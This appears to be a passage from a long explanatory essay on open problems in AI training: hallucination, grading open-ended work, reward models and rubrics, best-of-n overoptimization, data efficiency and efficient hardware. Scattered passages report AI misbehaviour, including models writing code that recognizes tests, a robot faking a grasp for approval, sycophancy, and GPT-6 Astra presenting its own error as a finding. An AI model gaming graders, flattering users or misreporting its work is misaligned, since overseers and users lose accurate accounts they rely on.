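A more fundamental change would be to have networks represent uncertainty explicitly. An ordinary network has one value for each weight, but the training data may be compatible with a range of values. If a weight could be anywhere from 4.9 to 5.1, an input of 2 gives an output between 9.8 and 10.2, while an input of 200 gives one between 980 and 1,020. A wide range is a sign that the prediction may be inaccurate. In a network with billions of weights, working out which ones matter most is impractical. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, describes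 a method by Wouter Edeling and Highfield's co-author Peter Coveney that estimates how uncertain weights affect some predictions without identifying the most important weights. Nobody has yet shown that the method can detect a chatbot's hallucinations.

### A new method or different incentives?

For questions of fact, different incentives seem enough to remove much of the weakness. Models of similar design differ more than tenfold in how often they guess, and a very small one guesses less often than most large ones. The network also seems to contain already the information a model needs to avoid many of its mistakes. Better ways to measure confidence would help with the rest, but companies can reduce confident falsehoods without them.

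Work would be much easier to divide between AI and people if AI gave fewer false answers. An insurer that asked Argon 100 questions like those in the test would get about 50 answers, 2 of them wrong, and its staff could research the other questions. Opus 5.5 would answer about 82, but 17 of those answers would be wrong and nobody would know which, so a careful insurer would have to check them all. Good calibration would also show when a model should search for an answer instead of relying on memory.

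Kahneman's problem is harder than answering a factual quiz, because an agent partway through a job has to judge its own plan. Suppose a mistake costs $500 and asking a person costs $20 of her time. Asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 4%, so the agent has to tell a 2% risk from a 6% one at every step. Developers could train for this by penalising the agent for both mistakes and questions, much as the scoring rule does, but they would need many examples of jobs that went wrong, including rare ones.

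Penalising mistakes also does little when the AI has misread the situation. A car that takes a flooded road for a wet one may be confident that it can drive on, and so not call for help. To notice the danger, it has to understand something about water and roads, so Kahneman's point about understanding still applies.

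## Work that cannot be graded automatically

A penalty for wrong answers can teach a model to admit ignorance, but only on questions with a known answer. Setting a company's strategy, writing an essay and choosing a research question have no known answer to check against. Reinforcement learning still needs a numerical reward for these tasks, and it isn't obvious where that number should come from.

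Code suits this training because, as Jason Wei argued, checking it is quick, cheap and reliable. Models sometimes cheat, for example by writing code that recognizes the tests, but developers can often catch this by adding new tests. Essays need a reader to grade them. If a model wrote eight drafts on each of 10,000 topics, someone would have to read 80,000 essays, which would take about ten years of full-time work at 15 minutes each. A strategy may take five years to succeed or fail, and the result depends partly on luck. Nobody knows how good a research question was until someone has tried to answer it.

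Robert Peake, a software engineer and poet, has proposed judging how exposed a job is to AI by asking whether a program can check the output and whether people agree on what good output looks like (reported in Neely, 2026, *AI came for work that is easy to grade*). Better graders might let programs check more kinds of output, but they can't resolve disagreement about what is good. If good readers disagree about a poem, there is no correct verdict for a grader to learn.

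### Epoch's test on its own work

Most tests of AI leave out work that cannot be graded automatically, because developers want tests they can run quickly and often. In 2025, OpenAI tried to include more of it with a test called GDPval. As *Real AI Agents and Real Work* explains, experts designed tasks that take a person four to seven hours, and other experts graded the results without knowing which came from an AI. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched the experts, but AI's effect on the economy was still small, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026).

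Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, a group that tracks AI progress, thought such tests still favored tidy tasks, so he tried to give AI three of his own tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked acceptable, but it explained the findings with claims it had no evidence for. Ho gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The model fixed some problems but introduced others, and Ho decided he would rather rewrite the article from scratch.

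Epoch has since expanded this into a larger test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, which had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt without human help. Epoch used a rubric that lists the requirements for an employee's work, and scored each model by the share of items it met. Epoch would hand over a task to a model only if the model scored 100%.

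In November, Epoch tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and graded their work by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The best result was in data center analysis, where two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

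A model can average 82% without passing any tasks because missing a single requirement fails the whole task, as in *Continual Learning Exam*. A fairly small improvement could therefore make many tasks automatable at once. Epoch has already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try.

The requirements that models miss also tend to be the harder ones. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of the October round, describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran. Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models, although its own mistake had caused them.

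Fable's 17-point lead is surprising because the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Equal benchmark scores evidently don't guarantee equal performance on less tidy work. But the ranking may depend on Epoch's choice of tasks. Epoch used about a dozen, so one very good or bad result can move an average by several points. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in fields such as law and chip design.

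On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that rates its own report above a better one is unlikely to revise its draft, and it would make a poor grader for training other models.

### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change. Wei's argument about verification also gives reason to expect a widening gap.

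Two recent papers fit this pattern. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce faults such as deception in a model, and measured success with public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI's work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Political scientists largely agree on what makes a study sound, but agree much less on what is worth studying.

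The best evidence against a growing gap comes from the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count it as a success only if a paying client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, while Fable 5 later succeeded on 15.8%. Some of the increase came from better software around the models, which makes no difference to a client.

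Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, goes further and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He asked the model to make the most impressive thing it could, and judged the resulting video to be expert-level. This is weaker evidence because the model could choose something it was good at, whereas clients usually ask for something specific.

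The gap is real, but it isn't clear that it is growing. Fable 5 still failed on 84% of freelance projects, but success on them had risen sixfold. Grading may not explain the whole gap either. Ho notes that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Total pay for software engineering is therefore about nine times as high, so AI companies would probably concentrate on code even if essays were just as easy to grade. An objective score also doesn't make a task easy. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents looking for a new training method achieved at most 15% of the improvement from a human-devised one.

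### Learning what people prefer

Developers have used human judgments as rewards for years. To avoid asking a person about every draft, they train a second network, called a reward model, to predict what people would prefer:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. The reward model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts its weights so that the preferred answer scores higher.
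4. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model grades new answers, and the language model trains on those grades.

If the two answers score *r*_A and *r*_B, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A is

*P*(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

For example, if A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that she picks A is 73%. The error, calculated with the same logarithmic formula as in pretraining, is 0.31 if she picked A and 1.31 if she picked B.

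The method can teach behavior that nobody knows how to define with rules. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used about 900 human comparisons of short video clips to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In 2022, OpenAI used the method to train models to follow instructions, and people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

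But this rewards a model for work that people approve of, which isn't always good work. In another of the 2017 experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found the same problem in language models in 2024. After training on human approval, a model was no better at difficult reading questions, but people with a few minutes to check its answers accepted 65% of the wrong ones, up from 41%. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

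### Rubrics

Developers can also divide a vague judgment into smaller ones. An expert writes a rubric for each task, another model decides which items the work satisfies, and the reward is the share of points earned. For a hospital's plan to shorten waiting times, an invented rubric might be:

- finds out where patients wait longest (4 points)
- estimates what each proposal would cost (3 points)
- names something the hospital should stop doing (2 points)
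- fits on two pages (1 point)

A plan that does everything except name something to stop would earn 8 points out of 10, for a reward of 0.8.

OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical advice, has more than 48,000 rubric items written by 262 doctors. OpenAI found that a model applying these items agreed with doctors about as often as the doctors agreed with each other. Later that year, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used rubrics as rewards in training, which improved medical answers more than having a model give each answer a single overall score.

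Rubrics work best when experts know in advance what a good answer contains. The hospital plan could satisfy every item in its rubric and still recommend closing the wrong ward. An original essay is even harder to grade, because its main strength may be a point that nobody thought to include in the rubric.

The grading model may also be biased. In a study of 20 models reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability doesn't reduce a model's preference for its own output, and can increase it. If so, waiting for stronger models won't fix the problem Epoch saw. Using a grader from another company might help, but it could share many of the same preferences. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which used an AI reviewer to score AI-written papers, concludes that nobody should trust that reviewer on its own. Reviews that considered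 the underlying research files exposed three kinds of failure.

### Waiting for the outcome

A developer could avoid graders by rewarding eventual outcomes, such as whether a company grew or whether other scientists used a result. Flattery can raise a reader's grade more easily than it can change these outcomes. But the reward comes late and is very noisy. If one strategy works 60% of the time and another 50%, it would take about 200 attempts at each to tell them apart with reasonable confidence, and few companies make that many attempts. An agent that made thousands of decisions along the way would also have to work out which ones mattered.

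A model can be trained to forecast without waiting for outcomes if the questions are about past events too recent for it to have read about. In 2025, Benjamin Turtel and colleagues trained a fairly small model this way on prediction-market questions, and it became about as accurate as OpenAI's o1. This works less well for strategies, because the record contains only the result of the strategy that the company chose. What would have happened under another strategy is a counterfactual question, the hardest of Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning.

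### How selection finds a grader's mistakes

A grader that is usually right can still do damage if a model produces enough drafts. For example, suppose a model writes three kinds of report:

- 79% are ordinary, and deserve 5 out of 10.
- 20% are good, and deserve 8.
- 1% contain a striking statistic that the model made up, and deserve 2.

The grader scores the ordinary and good reports correctly, but it gives a 10 to reports that contain an invented statistic. It is wrong about only one report in a hundred. The developer now has the model write *n* reports and keeps the one with the highest grade.

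| Reports written (*n*) | Average grade of the winner | What the winner deserves on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 9.3 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

Selection works well with 10 reports, because there is usually a good one and rarely a fraudulent one. With 100, the chance of at least one fraudulent report is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a fraudulent report always gets the highest grade. The grade keeps rising while the quality falls, so a developer who looked only at the grade would think the system was improving.

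Random errors also matter. If the grader's random errors vary as much as the reports' real quality, and both follow a bell curve, on average half of the winner's lead comes from error.

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect in 2022. They used one large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they chose the best of *n* answers by a smaller model's grades, the quality by the large model's standard followed

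*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

Here *d* measures the strength of selection, *α* is how fast quality improves at first and *β* is how much the grader's errors reduce quality. Quality peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and then falls. Larger graders with more training data allowed stronger selection before quality fell, but didn't prevent the decline.

Reinforcement learning is riskier than picking among drafts because it changes the model. If a fraudulent report scores 10, training strongly reinforces it, and the next batch contains more reports like it. To limit this, developers usually penalize the model for moving far from its starting point, stop training early, or keep collecting human judgments of its latest work.

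### Sutskever's missing sense of progress

A person writing a report can notice halfway through that the argument isn't working and change it, without waiting for a grade. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, thinks AI needs a similar ability.

In *Ilya Sutskever* (Patel, 2025), a November interview, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. He thought the second would have the better career. He said models are like the first student, only more so, which would explain why they do well on tests and then make strange mistakes at work.

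He also discussed value functions, an old idea in reinforcement learning. A value function estimates the reward an agent can expect from its present situation, *s*:

*V*(*s*) = the average final reward, given *s*

If success earns 1 and failure 0, *V*(*s*) is the chance of success from that point. A network can learn it by comparing successive estimates. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′ and receives any immediate reward *r*, the surprise is

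*δ* = *r* + *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

and training moves *V*(*s*) a small part of the way towards the new estimate. In this invented example, an agent repairs a website:

| What the agent does | *V* before | *V* after | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the fault | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Starts rewriting the wrong file | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Goes back and finds the real cause | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.6 |
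| Fixes it and earns the reward of 1 | 0.9 | – | +0.1 |

DeepSeek's method would give every step the same positive advantage because the repair eventually succeeded. With a value function, training can discourage the wrong turn and encourage the recovery. The agent could also use the value estimate while it works and abandon the rewrite as soon as the estimate drops.

Sutskever suspects that emotions do something like this for people. He told Patel about a man who lost his emotional processing through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions.

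Sutskever also said that anything an agent can do with a value function, it can do without one, only more slowly. He considered poor generalization the more fundamental problem but declined to say how he would fix it, which makes his position hard to test.

### How the argument has held up

In *The Ilya Sutskever interview*, Grudzień (2025) treats the point about value functions as the least controversial in the interview. Patel raised the practical objection that a half-finished line of reasoning is hard to evaluate. DeepSeek had tried to train networks to do this for R1, with little success. Sutskever replied that it might be difficult, but not beyond deep learning. ByteDance had already published some support for this in April 2025. Its VAPO method, which uses a value function, scored 60% on the 2024 AIME, about 10 points more than the company's best method without a value function on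 the same base model.

But AIME problems have known answers. A value function predicts the final reward, so if the grader gives high marks for invented statistics, the value function will count inventing a statistic as progress. A value function would help most on long tasks with a clear result, such as repairing software or running an experiment. For a strategy or an essay, someone still has to grade the final result accurately. Human emotions may be more useful than a value function because they also supply some of the goals.

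Evidence since then has given mixed support to Sutskever's view that models generalize dramatically worse than people. GPT-6 Astra learned dozens of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the human baseline, which is hard to reconcile with that view, at least in well-defined settings. Epoch's results fit it better, because models that settle for their first attempt and mistake their own error for a discovery seem to lack a good sense of how the work is going. But they may also have stopped at the first attempt because nobody rewarded them for making a second.

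If models could judge unfinished work well, people could delegate whole projects to them instead of pieces. A charity could ask for a fundraising plan and get the AI's fifth draft, after it had rejected four weaker ones. A researcher could leave an agent to run a pilot study, knowing that it would notice a broken setup and start again. Hong and colleagues point out that today a person has to find and fix each mistake. Where tastes differ, as with poetry, no grader could be right for everyone, but an assistant could learn what one reader likes.

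## Learning with less data and energy

To learn one reader's taste in poetry, an assistant would have to learn from the few dozen poems she has time to judge. Children seem much better than AI at learning from limited data. A child can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, a 2023 report on a contest in training language models on small amounts of text. Leading companies rarely publish how much text they use, but Alibaba said it trained Qwen3, an open model from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times 100 million. The contest report gave a figure of only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a child hears, because developers were using much less text then.

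Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. AI's sample efficiency looks terrible on these figures, but the comparison has problems.

### Is the comparison with children fair?

Qwen3 learned a lot that no child learns. Its training text covers 119 languages and dialects, as well as law, chemistry and computer code.

Children also get more than words. Parents often gesture as they speak, or refer to something the child can see (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*), so a word from a parent may teach more than a word from the television. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, assuming the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second and the child has been awake for 16,000 hours. That is roughly the size of Qwen3's training text. But most of what a child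 sees is nearly identical to what she saw a moment earlier. Children born blind also learn to talk well, so vision can't explain most of the gap in language.

Evolution may have done part of the training. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) cites evidence from developmental psychology that people have built-in biases about number, agency and space, and argues that the success of a general learning rule in AI doesn't rule them out. However, the human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit in about 750 megabytes, while the weights of Llama 3.1 70B take about 140 gigabytes. Evolution could pass on a good design and some useful expectations, but hardly the equivalent of a trained network.

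### Training on a child's ration of words

The BabyLM contest tests how much a network can learn from 100 million words, or from 10 million in a smaller category. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) sets out the 2026 rules, which also limit the total words a model reads, counting repeats, to ten times the size of the collection. Bazin and colleagues object that a child hears each sentence only once. The organizers had earlier defended repetition by arguing that people can keep learning from their memories, but Bazin and colleagues say the organizers gave no justification for this.

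The results are good for grammar. One test gives a model two sentences that differ in a single detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and checks whether it assigns the correct one a higher probability. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. But the entries did worse than people on a broader test of language understanding. The organizers also found that models with so little training couldn't reliably learn a task from examples in the prompt. Earlier research suggests that the mechanism for learning this way appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

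Many contestants tried to imitate how children learn by giving the model easy text first. The best entries instead changed the network's design or what it had to predict. Progress was uneven. In the 100-million-word category, no 2025 entry beat the previous year's winning design on the language tests.

### What happens when new text runs short

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula that predicts how well a language model will do from its size and the amount of training text:

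*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*L* is the loss, the model's average error in predicting new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains the three terms. *E* is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the loss added by having too few weights, *N*, and the third is the loss added by having too few training tokens, *D*. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments.

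With Hoffmann's constants (*E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28), a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens has a loss of 1.69 + 0.074 + 0.094, or 1.858. A model ten times as large would have a loss of 1.818. But no model trained on the same text could get below 1.784, because the data term would stay at 0.094. Halving that term would take about 12 times as much text.

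That much new text is unlikely to appear. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while the computing used for pretraining grows fourfold each year. After five years at those rates, developers would have about 1,000 times as much computing and 16% more text.

They can train on the same text repeatedly, but the formula assumes that every token is new. As Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, points out, it can't represent overfitting, which happens when a model memorizes details of its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Lovelace and colleagues therefore add a penalty, which in its simplest form is

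*P* × *R* × *N*/*U*

Here *R* is the number of extra passes through the text, *U* is the number of different tokens in it and *P* is a constant. Repetition does more harm when the model is large or the text is short.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that training on the same text a second time was worth 87–102% as much as training on an equal amount of new text. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after about five passes for models trained on 20 tokens per weight, and after about ten for models trained on 300. Chai and Xiong predict that, for a fixed collection of text, neither a larger model nor more passes will help beyond a certain point.

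### Getting more from the same text

Chai and Xiong used the same training method throughout, but a better method can move that limit. Kim and colleagues used much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A weight then stays large only if the data keep supporting it, which discourages memorization. For the largest models, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models kept improving on only 200 million tokens of training data. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

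Another method is to train several models from different random starting points and average their predictions. Suppose a text has two positions where only two tokens are possible. One model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 at the first position and 0.1 at the second, and another model does the reverse. Each has an average error of 1.20. Averaging their predictions gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 at both positions, which lowers the error to 0.69.

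Running eight models takes eight times as much computation as running one. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues had eight models generate text, then trained one small model on that text and the original data. The small model kept 83% of the benefit of using all eight.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (*q0*, 2026) get many models from a few long training runs. They save a version every two passes through the data, train most versions partly to imitate the one before, and then learn how much weight to give each version in the average.

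Developers can also have a language model write new versions of the text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a model rephrase each document 32 times. They got better results by splitting each document into pieces and inserting an explanation of how each piece leads to the next.

In the table, a data efficiency of 5 means that the study's baseline method would need five times as much real text to do as well.

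| Study | Method | Real text | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | one model, strong weight decay | 200 million tokens | 2.1 |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | average of five models | 200 million tokens | 3.75 |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | unlimited models of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 200 million tokens | 5.2 |
| Mandal and colleagues | average of many saved versions | 100 million tokens | 12.9 |
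| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | rephrased documents | 200 million tokens | 1.5 |
| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | documents with inserted explanations | 200 million tokens | 1.8 |

The studies used different baselines, so 12.9 isn't necessarily better than 5.2. Mandal and colleagues also used a lot of computing. They made 960 passes in total, which takes at least as much computing as one pass through 96 billion tokens. The synthetic text came from a Llama model that had itself learned from trillions of tokens, so some of that knowledge may have leaked into the new documents. Kim and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain.

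The biggest uncertainty is whether the gains would hold at a larger scale. Most of these experiments used 200 million tokens, and Qwen3 was trained on 180,000 times as many. Kim and colleagues predict from their fitted curves that the gains will persist. If a fivefold gain held at 10 trillion tokens, the loss would fall by about 0.035 according to Hoffmann's formula, nearly as much as if the model were made ten times as large.

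The gains may matter sooner for specialized training. Kim and colleagues trained eight copies of an existing Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Together, the copies did slightly better on mathematics tests than a single model trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens.

### Building in the right assumptions

Kahneman guessed that a machine would need some built-in expectations to learn from a few examples. The convolutional network is a successful example of this approach. It applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image. A layer with one unit per pixel of a 100 by 100 image would need 100 million weights if every unit were connected to every pixel. A convolutional layer that covers the image in 3 by 3 patches can use just nine. Because it reuses these weights, the network doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in the left corner and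 in the right corner.

Such assumptions matter less when data are plentiful. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google found that convolutional networks beat transformers at recognizing images after training on about a million pictures, but transformers did better with 300 million. This may explain why language model developers, who had plenty of text, built in so few assumptions. If text runs short, building them in could become worthwhile again.

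*Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (2026) describes a network that runs its data through the same layers twice, on the assumption that the same operations are useful at more than one stage. After training on 233 billion tokens, the network matched an ordinary model of about the same size trained on 400 billion. It needed 42% less text but about 17% more computing in total, because each token took about twice as much computing.

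### Cheaper ways to read long inputs

Other designs aim to save computing rather than data. Instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, as attention does, a state-space model keeps a running summary, *h*, of fixed size and updates it with each new token, *x*:

*h* ← *a* × *h* + *b* × *x*

If *a* is 0.5, *b* is 1 and the inputs are 4, 0 and 2, the summary goes from 4 to 2 to 3. Each token takes the same amount of computation however long the input is. In Mamba, a design that Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, the network sets *a* and *b* for each token, so it can keep a name and drop a filler word.

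Like the networks that store a text in their weights as they process it, these models are worse than models with full attention at retrieving exact details. Adding a little attention largely fixes this. In 2024, Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained models with 8 billion weights on the same data. One with attention in only 7% of its layers beat an ordinary transformer on all 12 standard tests, and they predicted that it would generate text up to eight times as fast.

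Several leading developers of open-weight models adopted mixtures like this in 2025 and early 2026, but few developers have abandoned attention entirely. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use ordinary attention in one layer out of four, which cuts the memory needed for a long context by about three-quarters. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, reported that a similar design generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. DeepSeek kept attention but limited it to 2,048 selected earlier tokens for each token. However, MiniMax went back to full attention for its M2 model because its mixed design had done worse on complicated reasoning.

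### Spiking networks and brain-like chips

The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses roughly 3,200 kilowatt-hours by the age of 18. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million chip-hours, on chips that use up to 700 watts each. That is up to 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, nearly 7,000 times as much. The comparison overstates AI's disadvantage, since millions of people can use copies of one trained model, whereas every child has to learn from scratch.

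Spiking networks are designed to save energy the way neurons seem to, by staying silent most of the time. Each unit adds up its inputs while the total slowly leaks away, and it sends a signal only when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose a unit has a threshold of 1, and at each step it keeps 90% of its total and receives an input of 0.4. Its total goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.08, so it fires on the third step and resets to zero. Units that receive no signals need almost no computation.

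Ordinary graphics chips gain little from this, because they work best when they process large blocks of numbers together. Neuromorphic chips, such as Intel's Loihi, compute mainly when a signal arrives and keep memory close to the circuits that use it, since moving data takes a lot of energy.

The savings are real but vary widely with the task. Applied Brain Research found that Loihi used 109 times less power than a graphics chip to detect spoken keywords, but only 5 times less than a chip designed for small devices. In 2025, Steven Abreu and colleagues ran a language model with 370 million weights on Loihi 2 and estimated that it used about half as much energy as transformers on a small graphics chip and ran up to three times as fast. IBM's NorthPole, which has brain-like memory but doesn't use spikes, ran a model with 3 billion weights, and IBM reported that it was about 73 times as energy-efficient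 as the fastest graphics chip in the comparison.

None of these systems has matched the largest language models, partly because of memory. Each NorthPole chip holds 224 megabytes, so a model with a trillion weights would need more than 2,200 chips even at 4 bits per weight. Data centers also narrow the gap in energy use by serving many users at once, which spreads the energy needed to fetch the weights across those users.

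Training is another obstacle. A spike either happens or doesn't, so the usual training method has no slope to follow, and researchers have to substitute an artificial one. Some would prefer rules closer to the brain's, in which each connection changes according to the activity of the neurons it joins, without an error signal sent back through the whole network. But in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that several brain-inspired rules did much worse than standard training on a large set of photographs, and nobody has since trained a leading language model with one.

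SpikingBrain, which researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released in 2025, avoids some of this difficulty by converting an existing transformer into a spiking network. The larger version has 76 billion weights. SpikingBrain runs on ordinary graphics chips, so its energy savings on neuromorphic (brain-like) chips are estimates. For now, these chips seem most useful in devices that must process sound or images all day on a small battery, such as hearing aids.

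### Where learning from less data would matter most

Some fields will never have much data. Doctors may know of only 300 people with a particular rare disease, and more funding can't increase the number of patients. If a fivefold gain in sample efficiency carried over to medical scans, a model could learn as much from those 300 patients as it now learns from 1,500. Averaging several models might help, but rephrasing the 300 records wouldn't reveal a symptom that none of the patients had.

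Many languages have the same problem. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) mentions an attempt to train small models in isiXhosa, a South African language for which researchers had no public collection of the kind of speech and text children encounter. Better sample efficiency would also help robotics, where someone has to record most demonstrations on a real machine. It could also let a hospital train a useful model on its own patients' records, without pooling them with other hospitals' records.

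## Where past breakthroughs came from and who foresaw them

Many of the methods described so far have worked only in small experiments, and nobody knows which of them will matter. The image networks of 2012, the transformer of 2017 and the reasoning models of 2024 give some idea of where to look. Each revived an older idea, but they needed very different amounts of computing power.

### Image networks, 2012

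ImageNet was a yearly contest in which programs had to identify which of 1,000 kinds of object a photograph showed. The best teams failed to reach 75% accuracy in the first two years, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020). In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won by almost 11 percentage points with a convolutional network now known as AlexNet.

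Very little in AlexNet was new. The roboticist Rodney Brooks traces it back to a 1943 model of the neuron, and says the kind of unit that networks still use dates from 1960. Yann LeCun had trained convolutional networks in 1989, and Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland had won smaller image contests in 2011 by running such networks on graphics cards. By 2012, Fei-Fei Li's team had also collected enough data, more than a million labeled photographs. Krizhevsky trained the network in less than a week on two video-game graphics cards that sold for about $500 each. The training took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ calculations.

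Other researchers recognized the importance of the result almost immediately. Nearly every team in the next year's contest used deep learning, and by March 2013 Google had bought the three researchers' new company. But Hinton had worked on deep learning since the 1980s, so the idea took about 25 years to gain wide acceptance.

### The transformer, 2017

Eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* to improve machine translation. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had developed attention in Montreal in 2014 as an addition to a recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time. The Google team removed the recurrent part and kept the attention, so a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips much better.

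Training the largest version took three and a half days on eight chips and about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ calculations. That was nearly 50 times as many as AlexNet needed, but a well-funded university lab could still have done it.

The team that designed the transformer already expected it to work for tasks other than translation, such as answering questions. Specialists agreed within about a year, when OpenAI used it to build its first GPT model and Google used it to build a language model called BERT. Most other people noticed only when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

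### Reasoning models, 2024

A large team built OpenAI's o1, including some people who had worked on the earlier breakthroughs. OpenAI lists Sutskever and Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the transformer paper, among the contributors. The model drew on two older ideas, reinforcement learning and the use of longer searches before difficult moves in game-playing programs. Another contributor, Noam Brown, had built poker programs, and has said that letting one think for 20 seconds about a hand helped as much as making its model 100,000 times larger.

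OpenAI didn't publish how much computing o1 needed, but DeepSeek did for its similar model. At rental prices for the chips, the reasoning stage cost only about $294,000, but it required a strong pretrained model, which had cost about $5.6 million to train. Pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, over 6 million times as many as training AlexNet took.

DeepSeek caught up with o1 in four months, but other companies may have benefited from the breakthrough more slowly. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in a comment thread (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, started in 2024) that OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic's speedup could therefore be a delayed effect of the same breakthrough.

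### Measuring progress in methods

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing it takes to reach the same ability. With a sixfold gain per year, if a model cost $36 million to train, an equally able one would cost $6 million a year later and $1 million the year after that, assuming the price of computing stayed the same.

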